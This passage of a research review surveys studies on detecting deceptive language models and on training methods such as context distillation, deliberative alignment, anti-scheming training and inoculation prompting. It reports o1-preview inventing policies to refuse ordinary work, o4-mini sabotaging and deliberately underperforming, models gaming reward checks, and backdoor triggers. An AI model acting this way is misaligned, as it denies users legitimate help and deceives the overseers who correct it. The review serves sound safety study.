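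Instructions can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim may not have been a lie. Uninstructed deception avoids these problems but has no label, because nobody assigned the aim. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but argue that researchers do not have enough reliable examples to find out.

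Most lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 of them and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the model layer the probe read.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured the shift directly in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest responses.

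| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Uninstructed lies | 0.980 | 0.934 |

Training on instructed lies lowered the score by only about four points here. However, a probe that also had to distinguish inventing facts from leaving them out transferred badly. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified 16.4% of uninstructed fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, compared with 92.5% and 77.1% after training on uninstructed lies. An instruction to lie makes the lie predictable before the response begins, but Luikham also found that almost nothing in the model's internal states predicted an uninstructed lie at that point (0.530, where chance is 0.5).

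Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger loss. Their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, played assistants that knew an embarrassing fact and had to answer a question about it. A detector gave the deceptive response a higher score than the truthful response to the same question 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but only 53% to 72% of the time for uninstructed ones. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because fewer than one in ten of the lies were uninstructed.

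The lies the detector missed were often mild. One response labelled deceptive disclosed that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, in nearly the same words as the truthful response. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Comparing responses to the same question also does not measure how well a detector recognises the situations in which a model tends to lie. Luikham pooled responses from different situations, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

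A detector can even rate uninstructed lies as more honest than true answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on labelled honest and deceptive responses and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. A simple probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model had been told to convince the user of something false about itself. It had an AUC of 0.13 when the model, without being told to lie, denied having dangerous knowledge. A score so far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false denials as more honest than the true answers. A probe trained on such denials scored 0.95, so the model's internal states did contain the information needed to detect them. On another model, Gemma-2-27B, the first probe scored 0.35 on the denials, a less extreme reversal.

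### Lies that training has put into a model

Some of those denials may not have been lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report labelling errors in the data on dangerous knowledge and point out that a model can learn to give a false reply without believing it is false. They therefore trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed what it believed. One model had learned that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

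They compared detectors on instructed lies and on these trained-in lies. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed | Balanced accuracy: trained-in | AUC: instructed | AUC: trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

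AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less than balanced accuracy for all three detectors, so part of the loss comes from thresholds that no longer fit. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained-in lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

The trained-in lies were also about different things from the instructed ones, which could explain part of the drop. To separate the effect of topic from that of training, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an untrained model hide the user's gender in the same way. The first and third detectors did little better than chance here too, so they fail on this kind of lie even when it is instructed. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the training caused its drop. This is the study's clearest evidence that the shift from instructed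 to trained-in lies itself makes detection worse. The real shift could be larger, because the researchers trained these models on behaviour that a system prompt had produced, and their lies may still resemble instructed ones.

More varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts of many kinds, about half of which contained a false statement. Most of the false statements contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them requires no knowledge of the model. At test time, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

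They tested the probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The median was 0.908. A much simpler method, which asks the model about the lie and compares its probabilities of admitting and denying it, had a median of 0.913. The large dataset therefore gave no clear advantage over the simpler method on this test.

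The most realistic test in *Telling FIBS* used false statements that no researcher had instructed or trained a model to make. It tested models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive political questions. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers left out answers that a judge did not rate as clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier.

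In a last experiment from the same study, the probe's success depended on the type of user named in the system prompt. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the system prompt identified a free user, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The model may not have represented the goal as its own in that setting, in which case there was no lie to detect. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the behaviour it was trained to hide.

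## Models trained under instructions that are later removed

The hidden instructions in the previous section differed from one example to the next, and a reviewer had to recognise their effects. Developers can also use context distillation, in which they give a model the same instruction every time, then train it to behave as if the instruction were still there after it is removed. This saves money because a long prompt adds computation to every request. It also frees up space in the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

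### Context distillation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique at Anthropic. Their prompt had about 4,600 words and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Let C be this prompt, p₀ the original model and X text from a large corpus. The student p_θ minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

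The original model reads each text with the prompt prepended, and the student learns to make the same predictions without the prompt.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself would have a different effect. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model given that prompt predicts 64 next, and context distillation trains the student to predict 64 without the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that text may consist of consecutive numbers, but it does not learn to predict 64 at the start of a text.

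The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones, and in the larger models both methods reduced toxic text by similar amounts. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues consider weak evidence that distillation lost something.

### Why a constant instruction can be learned completely

The irreducible loss described at the start came from hidden facts that vary while the student's input stays the same. A constant instruction does not vary. If z always equals c, the teacher's average behaviour is simply its behaviour under c, and the loss becomes

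L = KL( q(·|x,c) ‖ π(·|x) )

This is zero when the student does exactly what the instructed teacher does. In the spreadsheet example, suppose a company rule defines "clean up" as fixing the formatting. A teacher that has the rule in its prompt fixes the formatting every time, and a student can learn to do the same.

The instruction can differ between examples, as long as the student's input shows which one applies. The student still has to store the instruction in its weights, recall it at the right time and apply it to new inputs.

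Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) tested this on ten tasks in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The teacher received a task description with two good and two bad examples, while the student received only the input. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers. The teacher scored 43.4, and the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards. The student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

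The student therefore closed about three quarters of the gap. If the inputs show which task they belong to, the remaining gap comes from imperfect learning rather than missing information. One possible cause is that the practice inputs, which the teacher model wrote, differed from the test inputs.

Another experiment shows how a student can store an instruction but apply it at the wrong time. Snell and colleagues numbered four tasks and trained the student to do the right task when it saw the number. They then reassigned the numbers, trained it again and tested it. At first, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student reached 68% accuracy when an input came with the right number. When the number was for a different task, the student should have switched to that task, but it still did the original one with 61% accuracy. It had learned to choose the task by the kind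 of text, for example classifying the sentiment of anything that looked like a film review. When the researchers paired every number with inputs from all four tasks, the first figure rose to 70% and the second fell to 16%.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies context distillation to safety rules. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training starts with a model that is helpful but has had no safety training:

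1. Every training request belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. The developers put the rules for that category (the specification) in the system prompt.
2. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the specification filters out bad examples.
4. The developers remove the specification and fine-tune the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
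5. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the specification scores the student's new answers.

Yuan and colleagues explain that the generator's prompt contains the specification and an instruction to consult it before answering, while the student trains on the original request without either. The rules differ between categories, but the request normally shows its category, so the student can work out which rules to recall.

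In the last step, the grader receives the request and the final answer but not the chain of thought. BlueDot Impact's explainer *Deliberative alignment* says this is because a model penalised for its thoughts may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway.

Earlier methods used written rules only to produce labels, so the model had to infer the rules from many examples. This method teaches the model the content of the rules. Citing a worked solution the student hasn't been shown is leakage, but safety rules stay the same and a student can learn them, so the training is meant to make it cite them from memory.

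In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o1 how to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them. The user encodes the request in a simple cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request and recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law. It then refuses.

OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with the earlier GPT-4o in the o1 system card. The figures are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

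| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult harmful requests | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Safe responses in toxic real conversations | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Requests with images: safe responses | 99 | 96 |
| Requests with images: harmless ones answered | 48 | 96 |

o1 became safer on difficult requests without refusing more harmless ones. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the specification, because o1 also reasons at length and GPT-4o does not.

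The same system card documents cases in which a model recalled its policies incorrectly. A monitoring model searched 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for signs of deception. In 91 of them (0.09%), the model had made up a policy and withheld help because of it. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating. Because the search was for deception, it may have missed other invented policies.

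Researchers outside OpenAI have used the same method. *STAR-1* (2025) defines eight safety categories, writes a policy for each from the published rules of several AI companies, and generates reasoning and answers from requests combined with these policies. In many such projects, a strong model writes the training examples for a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied these weaker models and traced some of their remaining unsafe behaviour to their base models, so learning the rules had not fully replaced their earlier behaviour.

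### How far the training generalises

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether models also follow a stored specification in unfamiliar situations. They trained o3 and o4-mini on a specification against covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the training covered only one type of covert behaviour, but the rate of covert actions across 26 varied tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

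Part of this drop probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. After training, remarks about being tested appeared in 5.5% of o4-mini's chains of thought, up from 0.9%, and in 4.5% of o3's, up from 2.3%. Inserting or deleting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" changed the rate of covert actions. The improvement outside tests is therefore likely to be smaller, although nobody knows by how much.

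In a harder test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The sabotage mostly stopped, but further searching found cases in which the model still pursued its old goal. One of the researchers commented that almost the whole drop came from fine-tuning on the reasoning, which is the context distillation step, and that reinforcement learning removed the last few percent.

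Later training can weaken the effect of a stored instruction. After o4-mini's anti-scheming training, the researchers trained it further in general capabilities. In one test, it then deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 attempts, up from 0 of 600 before the further training. Its reasoning did not cite the specification in any of the 14, and often it had wrongly concluded that its developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis out of the paper because they had not checked it thoroughly enough.

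### Inoculation prompting

Context distillation trains a model to keep a behaviour after the instruction that produced it is removed. A model can also learn a behaviour this way by accident. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, cite an experiment in which removing explanatory context from training data made a model exploit flaws in its scoring more often. Inoculation prompting instead aims to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait in its training data. Developers add an instruction that asks for the trait, train on the combined text, and leave the instruction out at deployment.

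In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions without the instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead reduced the use of capitals while the model still learned to use Spanish. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

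The method also works when only some of the data have the trait. On data with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

Training a model under an instruction that is later removed can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated ways. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets that cause this. The broad misalignment became much rarer with all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, probably because the instruction described general malice and not the specific task.

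Inoculation can also protect against a backdoor, a trigger that someone plants in the training data to make a model misbehave. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose requests contained a trigger, with 6,000 secure ones. An instruction describing an assistant that is evil only when the request contains "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. Developers did not have to know what the trigger was, because the instruction did not name it. An instruction describing an evil assistant, with no mention of a trigger, was much less effective.

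### Why asking for a trait can suppress it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. As an invented example, suppose the model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 under the Spanish instruction. If the model chooses between only two languages, a Spanish example pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability of answering in Spanish. This factor is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

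Wichers and colleagues sketch a similar model in another 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They assume that training moves the trait to the level T\* that the labels reward, whatever the prompt. If the whole change carries over to a neutral prompt, the level there after training is

T_neutral(after) = T_neutral(before) + T\* − T_instructed(before)

For example, suppose that T\* is 0.9 and the trait's level before training is 0.1 with a neutral prompt and 0.8 with the instruction. Inoculated training raises the neutral level only to 0.2, while ordinary training raises it to 0.9. The best instruction is therefore one that strongly produces the unwanted trait before training and does not affect the wanted ones. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which elicited the trait more strongly suppressed it better. Developers can measure how strongly an instruction elicits the trait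 before paying for a training run.

Other experiments support the explanation. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed, as did a meaningless trigger. A system prompt therefore has to describe the trait, not just mark the training examples as different. Tan and colleagues also taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which the explanation does not account for.

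A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also ignore an instruction to be evil. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its inoculation prompts often failed to produce the harmful traits they described. The researchers wrote ten new versions of one prompt and chose the most effective, which told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor.

### Recontextualization

Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, apply a related idea to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text and a flawed reward may reinforce misbehaviour. They have the model answer under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, then pair the answer with a prompt that permits the misbehaviour and train the model on that pair.

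| Method | Instruction when the text is written | Instruction during training |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Asks for the wanted behaviour | None, or a shorter one |
| Inoculation prompting | Usually none | Asks for the unwanted trait |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour |

Suppose the reward sometimes favours a deceptive answer. The model generates its answers under an instruction to be honest, so most of them are honest. Training then replaces that instruction with a prompt that allows deception, which teaches the model to answer honestly even under that prompt. If a deceptive answer still earns a high reward, the permissive prompt makes it less surprising, as in inoculation. Azarbal and colleagues describe the method as distilling good instructions into a bad context.

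Recontextualization reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: pleasing an evaluator at the expense of answer quality, writing code that only passes incorrect tests, overwriting the function that scores the code, and flattering users. It can also slow learning. In one comparison that used a strong monitor to catch misbehaviour, it lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with standard training. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they do not claim it never hurts learning, only that it still allows large gains.

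### Traits that return

An inoculated model may have learned to show the trait in certain contexts instead of not learning it. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code, which still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You write secure code".

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the training data led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Without a system prompt, none of the trained models identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, they did so 90% of the time, and close paraphrases also brought the persona back. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt prevented this.

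General misalignment was harder to confine. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Under some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%, even where they did not identify as Hitler. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate was 6% without a system prompt and increased significantly with one that instructed the model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless character. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would miss these failures.

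Marking harmful training examples with a made-up word does not prevent similar cues from triggering misalignment later. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked such examples with a new token that the model had learned to associate with quarantine. After training on risky advice, the model became more misaligned whenever the system prompt contained a similar cue, such as "quarantine mode", even without the token. The same cues had made no difference before that training, so the fine-tuning had turned them into triggers.

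One possible remedy again uses self-distillation. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), the inoculated model answers without the inoculation prompt, then is trained to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Here the teacher lacks the instruction, and the student learns to ignore it. This directly covers the prompts developers include in training, but a trait can also return under prompts they did not anticipate.

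It may be partly possible to predict which prompts bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal states under different prompts, just before it began to respond. The closer a prompt's internal state was to the one produced by the inoculation prompt, the more strongly the behaviour returned. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording, which may help explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour. Developers could use this measure to choose which prompts to test before releasing a model.
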